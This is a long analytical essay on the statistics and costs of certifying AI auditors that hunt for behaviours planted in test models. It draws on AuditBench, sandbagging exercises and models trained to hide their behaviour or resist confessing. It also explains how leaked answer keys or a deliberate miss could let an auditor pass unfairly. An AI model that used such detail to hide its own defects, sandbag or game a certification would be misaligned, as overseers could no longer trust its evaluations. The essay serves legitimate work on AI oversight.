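Correlations in ordinary AI tests can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how closely results within a group agree. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the design effect was about 9.3, and the test gave as much information as roughly 1,000 independent questions. On a test that puts 250 maths problems into ten languages each, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28.

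Clustered standard errors don't work for small audit trials. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups did so at every sample size. After a perfect score, both standard errors are zero because the results don't vary.

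The organiser therefore cannot estimate the correlation from a perfect score. They could estimate it from other auditors who made mistakes on the same models, but those auditors may find different defects difficult. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, a change of tools reversed which behaviour was harder to identify. When they gave their agent summaries of automated test conversations, it identified the deferential models in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and the animal-welfare models in 37, down from 60.

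A cautious rival can assume a correlation of 1 and count 14 trials. The resulting 19% ceiling holds no matter how the four results for each behaviour are related, because an auditor can't find a behaviour in all four models more often than in any one of them. But the 14 behaviours must still be independent draws from the behaviours that concern the rival.

### Running the auditor again

If an AI agent finds the defect in all 16 of its runs on one model, its miss rate on that model is below about 17% at 95% confidence. Those runs give a much weaker bound on its miss rate across models, because they all test the same defect. An agent that always finds 5% of defects and never finds the rest would score 16 out of 16 on one model in twenty. At 95% confidence, the 16 runs therefore show only that the miss rate across models is below 95%, as a single successful run would.

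The error becomes serious when an organiser pools all the runs. Sixteen perfect runs on each of 56 models make 896 successes, which would give a ceiling of 0.3% if they were independent. Miller warns against calculating an error from pooled answers in this way. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For *M* independently chosen tasks with *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

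(variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / M

Increasing *N* reduces the variance within a task but not the variance between tasks. With enough attempts, an evaluator could know the success rate on every task in the set precisely and still be unsure about tasks outside it.

Miller works through a case in which the chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Answering every question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and six answers cut it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. By the same formula, 16 runs on each model would be worth about 2.7 times as many models with one run each, which is far weaker evidence than 16 times as many models would provide.

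Repeated runs help in deciding how to conduct a real inspection. Suppose two auditors each succeed in half of their runs. One has a 50% chance of finding any given defect in each run, while the other always finds half of the defects and never finds the rest. If an inspection uses five independent runs and counts a detection in any of them, the first auditor's miss rate falls to 3% and the second's remains 50%. Repetition also adds false alarms. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate per run would wrongly flag a clean model at least once in five independent runs 23% of the time.

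An inspection procedure that uses five runs should therefore use five runs in the trial too. The organiser would score the combined verdict on each model as one trial.

### Shared origins

Models with different planted behaviours can also be related. All 56 AuditBench models started from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and play the same fictional assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues note that auditing tools may work differently on other base models. They also trained the 14 behaviours into a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. An organiser could use these versions to check whether an auditor's skill carries over to another base model, but they add no new behaviours.

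Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If results on all 56 models had a correlation of only 0.1 because the models shared a base, the design effect would be 6.5 and the effective number of trials would be less than nine. The organiser could not measure this correlation within the set, because it would contain no second base model to compare with the first.

A shared training recipe can give many models the same unintended behaviour. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models had a bug that made them write the user's next message. It came from the data for one of the two kinds of training against confession. Of the 2,240 transcripts that showed the problem, 2,235 came from the 28 models trained with that data, which were half of the set. If the bug had remained, an auditor could have learned to recognise it as a sign of tampering, or been distracted by it. Either way, the results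 on those 28 models would have tended to rise or fall together.

The organiser can reduce these correlations by using several base models and recipes, preferably from teams that work separately. The organiser should also pair each behaviour with more than one recipe, because an auditor could otherwise seem good at finding a behaviour when it had only recognised the recipe.

### What an average can hide

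Even a perfectly measured average miss rate can mislead a treaty party. Suppose planted defects fall into 14 equally common classes, and an auditor always finds every defect in 13 classes and none in the fourteenth. Its average miss rate is 1/14, or about 7%.

If the organiser draws 29 models at random from these classes and requires a perfect score, the auditor passes whenever none of the models comes from the fourteenth class, which happens (13/14)²⁹ ≈ 12% of the time. The resulting certificate of an average miss rate below 10% is correct. But a state that discovers the weakness can put all its hidden defects in the fourteenth class, and the auditor will miss every one.

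The average applies to real defects only if they are spread across the classes in the same proportions as the test models. That may be a reasonable assumption for accidental flaws, but a cheater chooses the class, so a rival needs to know the miss rate in the auditor's worst class. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The organiser can catch a complete blind spot with only 14 models, one from each class. The auditor in this example would always fail that test. A partial blind spot is harder to catch. An auditor who misses half of the defects in one class and none elsewhere would still pass a test with two models per class 25% of the time.

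The zero-miss formula gives the ceiling for each class, assuming independent trials within it:

| Models in each class | Models in all 14 classes | Ceiling for each class, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 95% |
| 4 | 56 | 53% |
| 10 | 140 | 26% |
| 29 | 406 | 9.8% |

An auditor with a perfect score on a set like AuditBench, which has four models per behaviour, could therefore still miss half of the defects in some class. Bringing that possible miss rate below 10% in every class takes 29 models for each of the 14 classes, or 406 in total.

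As with the separate ceilings for misses and false alarms, 406 models are enough if the accreditation body announces only a pass or a fail and fails the auditor for a single miss in any class. If it publishes a ceiling for each class whatever the results, at least one of the 14 ceilings would be too low 49% of the time for an auditor with a miss rate of exactly 10% in every class. The Bonferroni correction allows each ceiling a 0.05/14 chance of error, or about 0.36%, which takes 54 models per class. Having 95% confidence in all 14 ceilings at once therefore takes 14 × 54 = 756 models.

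Requiring a perfect score on so many models is also strict. An auditor who misses 1% of defects in every class would find all 406 defects only 1.7% of the time. If the trial used 61 models per class and allowed up to two misses in each, that auditor would pass 72% of the time and the 10% limit would still hold for every class, but the trial would need 854 models.

### Borrowing evidence from other classes

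These totals treat each class as if results from the other 13 were irrelevant to it. Many statisticians would call this wasteful, because an auditor who finds every defect in 13 classes is probably competent in the fourteenth. A *hierarchical model* uses the results from all the classes. It gives each class its own miss rate but assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the results. The estimate for a class with few trials then moves towards the average of the others, an effect called "partial pooling".

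*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software developed at the UK AI Security Institute that applies such models to AI evaluation. It recommends these models particularly for groups with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional methods become unreliable. It does not apply a separate correction for multiple comparisons, because the model estimates all the groups together.

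A simplified calculation shows how many models an organiser could save by using results from other classes. Suppose those results suggest that miss rates average 5% and follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which puts most of them near zero. Using this distribution as the prior is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior and observing 18 trials without a miss in the new class. Ten real trials without a miss then give an upper bound of 9.8% on the miss rate, so the organiser would need 140 models instead of 406.

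The ten trials alone support a ceiling no lower than 26%. The rest of the reduction comes from assuming that this class resembles the others. The assumed distribution gives a class about a two-in-a-million chance of having a miss rate above 50%, so it nearly rules out serious blind spots before the auditor examines any model from the class.

The underlying assumption, which statisticians call *exchangeability*, is that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect a higher miss rate in one particular class than in another. Medical researchers rely on it in "basket trials", which test one drug on several groups of patients who share a genetic marker. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* explains that methods for borrowing information across groups share the assumption that response rates follow a common distribution. The shared marker gives a biological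 reason to expect similar responses. Even so, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) caution in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* that although borrowing makes estimates more precise, it can also bias them and raise error rates.

The assumption is weaker for AI auditors. Finding flattery in a model's ordinary replies may take quite different skills from finding a loyalty that appears only in discussions of one country. A cheating state would also look for the class of behavior least like the others.

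*How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* describes a more cautious model, which gives each group some prior probability of being unlike the others and analyses it separately in that case. Suppose that, in the example above, a class analysed separately would start from a uniform prior. After ten flawless trials, a state that gave the class a 50% chance of resembling the others would get a ceiling of 12%, while a state that gave it a 10% chance would get 20%. The two states could therefore disagree about whether the auditor had met a 15% limit, even though they had seen the same results.

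For that reason, the states should base the pass mark for each class on trials from that class alone. A hierarchical model can still help the organiser plan those trials. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses related models to estimate the difficulty of individual test items. An organiser could use such estimates, based on earlier auditors' results, to find the classes where a weakness is most likely and build extra test models for those first.

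## The cost of test models and ways to need fewer

Setting a 10% ceiling on misses and a 5% ceiling on false alarms takes 88 test models. Setting a 10% ceiling on misses in each of 14 defect classes takes 406 models with planted defects alone. The organiser has to build each model, validate it, have it audited, and replace it once its secret is out. For an examination with N test models, the total cost is

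F + N × [(B + V) / (Y × K) + A]

where

- F is the fixed cost of running the examination, such as the referee's time
- B is the cost of building one candidate model
- V is the cost of validating one candidate
- Y is the share of candidates that pass validation
- K is the number of examinations in which a model can serve before the organiser must replace it
- A is the cost of one audit

Dividing by Y adds a share of the cost of rejected models to each usable one, and dividing by K spreads the resulting cost over several examinations. If planted-defect and clean models cost different amounts, the organiser can calculate the bracket separately for each kind. All dollar totals below are estimates that combine list prices with assumed quantities.

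### Building a model

AuditBench describes a largely automated way to make test models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. For some test models, they had another AI model write 3,000 conversations that displayed the chosen behaviour, and mixed these with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the others, they generated 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations that had revealed the behaviour. They then trained each test model on its collection using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

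The resulting models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues added a second stage. An automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, another model rewrote the confessions to remove the revealing parts, and the researchers trained a second add-on with the rewritten versions.

The computing for such a model is cheap. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) lists a charge of $2.90 per million training tokens for LoRA training on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. The number of tokens depends on the length of the texts and on a billing rule. According to Together AI's *Pricing*, a customer who does not pack short texts together pays for each one as if it had the maximum length. With assumed text lengths, the first training stage would cost:

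| Training data | Tokens billed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 conversations of 1,500 tokens, packed | 9 million | $26 |
| 40,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, packed | 40 million | $116 |
| 40,000 documents, unpacked, maximum length 8,192 | 328 million | $950 |

Writing the documents can cost more than training on them. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $12 per million output tokens, so 40 million tokens of text would cost $480. A reasonable allowance for computing is $1,000 per model, including the second stage.

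People's time is harder to estimate. An organiser who reuses an automated recipe may need only a few hours for each model. The sandbagging exercise needed more, because its builders were trying to defeat skilled auditors. Taylor and colleagues describe a team of three or four people who built five models for each game.

### Validating it

A trial is useless if the attempt to plant a defect failed, because an auditor who reports nothing may be right. In the sandbagging exercise, the password had to produce a ten-point improvement that also passed McNemar's test, a statistical check for paired results, on 100 questions.

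Many candidates may fail such checks. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in experiments, and seven passed. They had set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed the ordinary model's by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points.

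At that yield, an organiser who wants 29 valid models should expect to build about 54 candidates (29 / (7/13)). Building 54 gives only about an even chance of getting enough valid models, and a 95% chance takes about 65. The yield is also uncertain. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for seven out of 13 runs from 25% to 81%, so the expected number of candidates could be anywhere from 36 to 116.

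The yield also depends on the test. Kane and colleagues screened smaller, 14-billion-parameter versions of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of the larger ones showed their behaviour more strongly than the ordinary model did, but that standard is much easier to meet.

A demanding standard can also distort the examination by excluding subtle defects. The six models that failed Kane and colleagues' screening included one with a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and a rival would badly want to know whether an auditor could find a defect like that. If an organiser discards every model with a faint defect, a pass is evidence only that the auditor can find conspicuous ones. It would be better to accept a low rate of misbehaviour and use more prompts to confirm it. If a model misbehaves on 30 of 300 prompts and the ordinary model on six, the defect is faint but the difference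 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Auditing it

The 160 and then 80 person-hours that the auditing team had for five models in the sandbagging exercise come to 32 hours per model for the first phase alone and 48 for both. At those rates, larger examinations would take:

| Test models | Person-hours at 32 each | Person-hours at 48 each |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 928 | 1,392 |
| 88 | 2,816 | 4,224 |
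| 299 | 9,568 | 14,352 |

If a full-time specialist works 1,800 hours a year, 88 audits would take one person one and a half to two and a half years, and 299 would take five to eight years.

The organisers set these hours as time limits, so they don't show how long a good audit takes. They exclude the time the team spent preparing its methods, and the team still ran out of time for some checks it wanted to do. Easier models need less work. The practice game allowed 40 person-hours for five simple models, or eight hours each, and the researcher and agent who examined Anthropic's three saboteurs and two clean models needed two hours for all five. The trial should allow the same hours as a real inspection, so a treaty that provides for long inspections also makes certification expensive.

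AI auditors are far cheaper. An AuditBench investigation ends after the agent has written 25,000 tokens, which would cost $1.25 at the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra. The agent also rereads its growing notes at every step. If it took 50 steps and read 50,000 tokens at each, the input would cost $25 at full price, or $2.50 if OpenAI's discount for repeated text applied to all of it. Toolradar (2026) lists Nvidia H100 processors at $3.99 to $5.49 an hour, so running the test model on four of them for an hour-long audit would cost $16 to $22. The total would be less than $50.

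### A sample budget

Suppose that skilled labour costs $100 an hour, a round figure for illustration rather than a market rate. Suppose also that building a candidate takes ten hours and $1,000 of computing, that validating it takes another ten hours, that seven in 13 candidates pass, and that the organiser uses each model once. A valid model then costs $3,000 / (7/13), or about $5,570. For 88 models, leaving out fixed costs:

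| | Human team | AI agent, one run per model | AI agent, 16 runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid model | $5,570 | $5,570 | $5,570 |
| Auditing it | $3,200 to $4,800 | $50 | $800 |
| All 88 | $770,000 to $910,000 | $495,000 | $561,000 |

Auditing accounts for 36% to 46% of the total cost when a human team does it. When an AI agent examines each model once, the models account for 99% of the total cost. Running the agent fifteen more times on every model would add only 13% to that total, but would provide little new evidence about defects the agent has not seen. New models provide that evidence, and automating the auditor does not make them cheaper.

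Building several versions of one behaviour is a false economy because their results are correlated. Suppose that designing a new behaviour costs $2,000 and that each version costs $5,000 to train, validate and have audited by people. Four versions of one behaviour then cost $22,000. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.6 independent trials, at $13,750 each. A single version of a new behaviour provides one independent trial for $7,000. Even if automation cut the cost of each version to $1,000, the four versions would cost $3,750 per independent trial, compared with $3,000 for a new behaviour.

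### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed plan uses nearly all its models even when the early results are decisive. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, checks after every trial whether the evidence is already strong enough to stop.

The organiser first chooses two miss rates to tell apart, such as 2% for a good auditor and 10% for a poor one. After each trial, the organiser calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be from the poor auditor than from the good one. A detection multiplies this ratio by 0.90/0.98, or 0.918, and a miss multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5. After *d* detections and *x* misses, the ratio is therefore

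0.918ᵈ × 5ˣ

Wald derived the stopping points from the error rates the organiser will tolerate. If the organiser accepts a 5% chance of passing the poor auditor and a 10% chance of failing the good one, the auditor passes when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90, or 0.056, and fails when it rises to 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The trial continues while the ratio is between those values. An auditor who misses nothing passes after 34 detections, because 0.918³⁴ is just below 0.056. Each miss cancels the effect of about 19 detections.

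Wald's formula for the average length of the test gives 46 models for an auditor with a 2% miss rate. The formula is approximate, because it ignores the amount by which the last result overshoots a stopping point. Following every possible sequence of results gives an average of 50, and shows that the auditor with a 10% miss rate would pass 5.2% of the time, slightly more than the organiser intended. Requiring one more detection at each stage corrects this. The rules are then:

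| Misses so far | Auditor passes on reaching | Auditor fails if the latest miss came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 detections | – |
| 1 | 54 detections | cannot fail yet |
| 2 | 73 detections | the first 13 trials |
| 3 | 92 detections | the first 33 trials |
| 4 | 111 detections | the first 53 trials |

With these rules, the poor auditor passes 4.7% of the time and the good one 94% of the time, almost the same rates as under the fixed plan that allows three misses in 76 models. But on average the good auditor needs only about 52 models, nearly a third fewer, and the poor one fails after about 30.

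The organiser still needs a reserve of models, because an unlucky sequence can run past 100. On average the test saves audits, but it saves models only if the unused ones stay secret and the organiser can give them to the next candidate. The test also takes more calendar time, because the organiser has to score each verdict before deciding whether to send another model.

The organiser needs a second test of the same kind for false alarms, with its own two rates, run on the clean models. If one test finishes first, the organiser should keep sending both kinds of model until the other is done. Otherwise all the remaining models would be of one kind, and an auditor might notice.

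The certificate must also describe the rule correctly. For 35 detections in 35 trials, the ordinary zero-miss formula gives a ceiling of 8.2% on the miss rate, but it assumes that a single miss would have failed the auditor. Under this rule, the auditor could have missed one and continued. The organiser can therefore claim only that an auditor with a miss rate of 10% or more would pass less than 5% of the time, which is what the rule was designed to show.

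### Using the strength of the signal

Scoring each trial as a hit or a miss discards information. An inspector whose instrument reads far above the alarm threshold on every flaw has given better evidence than one whose readings barely exceed it, although both score 100%. The limited-sample method that Koshti and colleagues developed for NASA uses the readings and needs as few as ten flawed specimens instead of 29.

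The inspector measures the signal from each of the ten flaws, which must all be of the same target size, and takes at least 40 readings where there is no flaw. The analyst then calculates two limits:

highest threshold that still catches 90% of flaws = average flaw signal − k₁ × standard deviation of flaw signals

lowest threshold that keeps false calls to 1% = average clean signal + k₂ × standard deviation of clean signals

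The multipliers come from tables for 95% confidence. For ten flaws, k₁ is 2.355, and for 29 it is 1.788. If the analyst knew the true average and spread, 1.28 would be enough, but k₁ has to be larger because both are estimated from a small sample. With 40 clean readings, k₂ is 2.941. The inspector passes if the alarm threshold is below the first limit and above the second.

In one of Koshti and colleagues' examples, 11 flaws gave signals averaging 534.7 with a standard deviation of 118.6. The inspector passed narrowly because the first limit, 265, was just above the second, 255. In another example, with ten flaws, the margin was much wider, with limits of 71 and 20.

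Small samples make capable inspectors fail more often. Koshti and colleagues simulated 500 demonstrations at each of several sample sizes, based on the narrow case, in which the true limits were well apart (382 and 236). About 30% of the demonstrations failed with 10 flaws, compared with about 5% with 20. An inspector who fails may add specimens but may not measure the old ones again.

The limited-sample method needs fewer readings because it assumes that the signals, or some transformation of them such as their logarithms, follow a normal distribution. The analyst can then estimate how rare an extreme reading is without seeing one. With 40 clean readings and no false call, the method supports a ceiling of 1% on the false-call rate. Counting alone would support a ceiling of about 7% from the same readings, and would need 299 to reach 1%. Ten readings are too few to check the assumption, so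 Koshti and colleagues want it supported by the physics of the instrument and by larger sets of earlier data. They regard the method as invalid if there is any reason to doubt the assumption. They also exclude inspections that record only whether the inspector found a flaw, because hits and misses contain no signal strengths from which to estimate an average and a spread.

An AI auditor that reports only "defect" or "no defect" is therefore ineligible. One that gives each model a suspicion score from 0 to 100 looks more suitable, but its scores may not be normally distributed. Scores bunch up near the ends of a fixed scale, and Koshti and colleagues warn that clipped signals are unlikely to be normal. An auditor may also have blind spots, which produce two clusters of scores instead of one bell curve.

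Suppose an auditor gives 85% of defective models scores close to 90, with a standard deviation of 5, and gives the other 15% scores near zero. There is a 20% chance that a sample of ten defective models would include none of the low-scoring ones. The first limit would then be about 78, and if clean models scored well below that, the auditor would pass as catching at least 90% of defects. The same auditor would pass the 29-out-of-29 test only 0.9% of the time.

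Graded scores may suit narrower tools better. For example, a detector that measures one kind of internal activity could have a stable distribution of readings for a single defect class. Its developers would need many models from that class to establish the distribution, but later candidates using the same tool might need only ten models.

### Two auditors on every model

If two auditors each miss 10% of defects and their misses are independent, both will miss a given defect 1% of the time. An inspection that accepts a report from either one would seem to miss a tenth as many defects as one auditor alone, without a better auditor.

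The gain shrinks quickly if the auditors tend to miss the same defects. For two auditors with a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of *r* between their misses, the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09r:

| Correlation between the auditors' misses | Miss rate of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

AuditBench shows how much the choice of partner matters. The agent with ordinary chat access was better at finding the hidden concern for animal welfare, and the agent with summaries of automated test conversations was better at finding the habit of deferring to mistaken users. If separate runs on the same behaviour are independent, these pairs would have the following miss rates:

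| Pair of auditors | Animal welfare | Deferring to users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with chat access | 0.4% | 54% | 27% |
| One with chat access, one with summaries | 2.6% | 26% | 15% |

Each agent alone misses about 40% of the defects in this comparison, so if their misses were independent, either pair would miss about 16%. The matched pair misses many more because both agents struggle with the same behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviours because the contrast was strong, so the mixed pair's result is a favourable case.

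Different tools can also share a weakness. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, the agent succeeded less often with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat access alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A second auditor with a different tool would probably miss many of the same defects in these models.

A small trial also can't establish that two auditors miss defects independently. If both find all 29 defects, there are no misses to compare, so the results can't show whether they would miss the same ones. To show directly that the pair misses less than 1%, the organiser again needs 299 models, with two audits of each, which would take human teams 19,000 to 29,000 person-hours.

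Pairing does help auditors pass a more modest test. If each auditor has a 5% miss rate and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.25% of defects and has a 93% chance of finding 29 out of 29, compared with 23% for either auditor alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, the pair's chance falls to 66%. The organiser would have to certify the pair as a single auditor, and both members would have to take part in every real inspection. The pair must also pass on the clean models, where a second auditor adds false alarms. If each auditor independently raises false alarms on 5% of clean models, the pair would do so on almost 10%.

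### Using the same models again

Reusing test models is the most effective way to cut the cost of examining AI auditors. If each model could be used in five examinations, the cost of examining an agent once on each of 88 models would fall from $495,000 to about $102,000. The cost for a human team would fall by a smaller proportion, from $770,000–$910,000 to $380,000–$520,000, because people still have to be paid for every audit.

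The organiser can reuse a model with a new human team after another team has learned its secrets. It can also reuse a model with the same AI agent by restarting the agent without its memories, but the agent's sponsor may have kept a record of what the agent found. The organiser should therefore run the agent on the organiser's own computers, erase any transcripts the sponsor could reach, and announce only the overall result.

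Published collections of test models are unsuitable for secret examinations because a developer could train an auditor on them, deliberately or by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's models, along with the training data and software used to build them, and Taylor and colleagues released their sandbagging models. Both collections are valuable for practice.

Developing auditing tools also uses up test models. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 AuditBench models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, for adjusting their tools. The other 44 models include further versions of those six behaviours, so only eight behaviours were not used in development. An organiser certifying an auditor would need to know which behaviours its developers had practised on and leave those out of the test.

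A few leaked answers can make the test much easier to pass. An auditor with a 10% miss rate normally has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-out-of-29 test. If it already knows the answers for ten of the models, it has to find only 19 defects itself, and its chance of passing rises to 14%. If it knows 20 of the answers, the chance is 39%. The organiser should count a model towards the 29 only if its answer has not leaked. The other models could be used in the five-model screening test, where a lucky pass does less harm because the auditor still has to take the full examination.

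## What a distrustful rival can conclude from a pass

An organiser's 95% confidence describes the test, not any one auditor. A rival who hears of a pass wants to know how likely it is that this auditor misses more than 10% of defects. That probability is a degree of belief, and it depends on what the rival thought of the auditor and the examination beforehand. In *From Hume to Jaynes*, Costa (2025) also distinguishes how often a rule succeeds from what anyone should believe in a single case.

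All the beliefs calculated below belong to hypothetical states.

### From a pass to a belief

Bayes' rule turns a test result into a belief:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

If a rival knows that the auditor's miss rate is either 2% or 10%, it can work out how much a pass should change its mind. An auditor with the 2% rate is about 12 times as likely to find all 29 defects, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by about 12. A rival that began with even odds should now be 92% sure that the rate is 2%, and one that began by thinking that only one auditor in ten was that good should be 57% sure.

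Real miss rates can take any value, so the rival has to spread its initial belief, or prior, over the whole range from 0% to 100%. Statisticians usually do this with a Beta distribution, whose height at miss rate *m* is proportional to

m^(a−1) · (1 − m)^(b−1)

The rival chooses *a* and *b*. The expected miss rate is a/(a + b), and larger values of *a* and *b* represent a firmer opinion. Beta(1,1) is flat and represents complete uncertainty. Beta(5,5) also averages 50% but puts 95% of the belief between 21% and 79%.

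A Beta(a, b) prior on the miss rate *m* is easy to update. The chance of *x* misses and *d* detections is proportional to mˣ(1 − m)ᵈ, and multiplying the prior by this expression adds the exponents, so the new distribution is Beta(a + x, b + d).

If a rival initially considers every miss rate equally likely, then after *n* straight detections the rival's posterior for the miss rate is Beta(1, n + 1), and the chance that the rate is above 10% is 0.9^(n+1). After 28 detections that chance is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so the rival is 95% sure that the rate is below 10%. A rival who starts from a Beta(5,5) prior needs 80 straight detections to be equally sure.

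The figure of 0.9²⁹ has appeared before, as the chance that an auditor with a 10% miss rate passes the 29-out-of-29 test. The match follows from an identity that holds whenever *a* and *b* are whole numbers:

chance that a Beta(a, b) miss rate is above c = chance of at most a − 1 misses in a + b − 1 trials at miss rate c

To see why, suppose we draw *a* + *b* − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. The *a*-th smallest has a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. It is above *c* exactly when at most *a* − 1 of the numbers are below *c*, and each number has probability *c* of being below *c*, the same as the probability of a miss.

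After 80 detections, the second rival's distribution for the miss rate is Beta(5,85). It therefore still gives a probability of just under 5% to a miss rate above 10%, which equals the chance of at most four misses in 89 trials if the miss rate is 10%. Allowing up to four misses in 89 trials is also the next binomial plan for a 10% ceiling, following the one that allows up to three in 76. In effect, this rival reasons as if it had already seen the auditor miss four of nine trials.

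### Two readings of one result

Four states with different priors would read the same perfect score as follows:

| Prior for the miss rate | Average expected | Straight detections needed for 95% belief in a rate below 10% | Belief after 29 out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,19) | 5% | 10 | 99% |
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 28 | 96% |
| Beta(2,2) | 50% | 43 | 84% |
| Beta(5,5) | 50% | 80 | 33% |

The state in the last row still thinks the auditor probably misses more than 10% of defects, while the state in the first row has hardly any doubt left. Both applied the same rule to the same data, so neither has made a mistake. Each may have good grounds for its prior. The best AuditBench agent missed 42% of planted defects, so a state that knew only of such agents could reasonably expect about 50%. A state that had watched this auditor succeed for years could reasonably expect 5%.

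More trials would narrow this gap. After 100 detections in 100 trials, the state with the flat prior would be more than 99.9% sure and the state with the Beta(5,5) prior 98.7% sure. But this narrowing depends on both states knowing how the examination produces its results. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about that process can leave people with substantially different beliefs after unlimited evidence.

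### If the answers may have leaked

An organiser who knows which answers have leaked can leave those models out of the count. A rival seldom knows this, especially if the other state helped to run the examination. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5% chance that the auditor had the whole answer key, which would guarantee a perfect score, and is completely uncertain about an honest auditor's miss rate. The auditor then finds 29 defects out of 29.

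An honest auditor with miss rate *m* would do this with probability (1 − m)²⁹. Averaged over all miss rates from 0% to 100%, that comes to 1/30. The perfect score therefore had two possible routes:

leak: 0.05 × 1 = 0.050

honest auditor: 0.95 × 1/30 = 0.032

The leak accounts for 0.050/(0.050 + 0.032), or 61%, of the total probability of the score. A rival who thought a leak unlikely before the examination should now think it more likely than not, because the score was 30 times as probable with a leak as without one. In general, this factor is *n* + 1 after *n* straight detections.

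If the answers leaked, the score carries no information about the auditor's skill, and the chance of a miss rate below 10% is still the 10% that the flat prior gave it. If they did not leak, the chance is 96%. The rival puts the probability of a leak at 61% and of no leak at 39%, so the overall chance of a miss rate below 10% is 43%.

Both priors affect the result. This table gives the belief in a leak after 29 out of 29:

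| Belief in a leak beforehand | Beta(1,19) for an honest auditor | Beta(1,1) | Beta(5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 80% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 23% | 98% |
| 5% | 12% | 61% | 99.5% |

A state that expects auditors to be good can explain a perfect score without suspecting a leak. But a state with the Beta(5,5) prior would have given an honest perfect score about one chance in 4,000, so almost any prior suspicion of cheating makes cheating the more likely explanation.

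The natural response is to run a longer examination, but this makes matters worse. For the rival with the flat prior and the 5% suspicion, the belief that the miss rate is below 10% changes as follows:

| Straight detections | Belief in a leak | Belief in a miss rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46% | 49% |
| 29 | 61% | 43% |
| 100 | 84% | 24% |
| 299 | 94% | 15% |

The rival's confidence that the miss rate is low peaks at 49% after 15 detections. Beyond that point, each success is stronger evidence of a leak than of skill.

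The suspicion would rise less for a rival with more faith in honest auditors. Costa describes a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed, which here would put half the belief on an auditor who never misses and spread the other half evenly over all detection rates. With that prior, the 5% suspicion rises to 9% after 29 detections and levels off just below 10%. But no prior lets a perfect score reduce the suspicion below 5%, because a leak guarantees such a score and an honest auditor can't be more likely than that to achieve one.

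*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same pattern in police line-ups. It assumes even odds of guilt beforehand and a 1% chance that something about the line-up steers every witness towards the suspect. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper links this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that required acquittal if the judges voted unanimously for death.

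By the same logic, the rival should trust a slightly worse score more than a perfect one. If a leak always produces a perfect score, a single miss rules out a leak. After 28 detections out of 29, the rival's belief that the miss rate is below 10% is 82%, compared with 43% after a perfect score. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports a similar reversal for safety-critical software whose test runs may not be independent. In some of its scenarios, a few failures justified more confidence than none. An audit organiser can't exploit this, though, because if the pass mark allowed a miss, an auditor with the answer key could miss one defect on purpose.

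### Counting only trusted models

A rival may doubt a pass because someone else could have leaked the answers to the auditor. It can remove that doubt by building some of the test models itself and keeping their answers secret. Suppose two states each build 29 models with planted defects, and each keeps its answer key to itself until the auditor has given its verdicts. If the auditor examines all 58 models and finds every defect, each state has 29 trials it trusts and can ignore the other 29.

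With a flat prior, the trusted half of the trials alone makes a state 96% sure that the miss rate is below 10%. The 29 detections in the other half can't lower that confidence. It stays at 96% if the other state leaked its answers, since those detections are then worthless, and rises to 99.8% if it did not.

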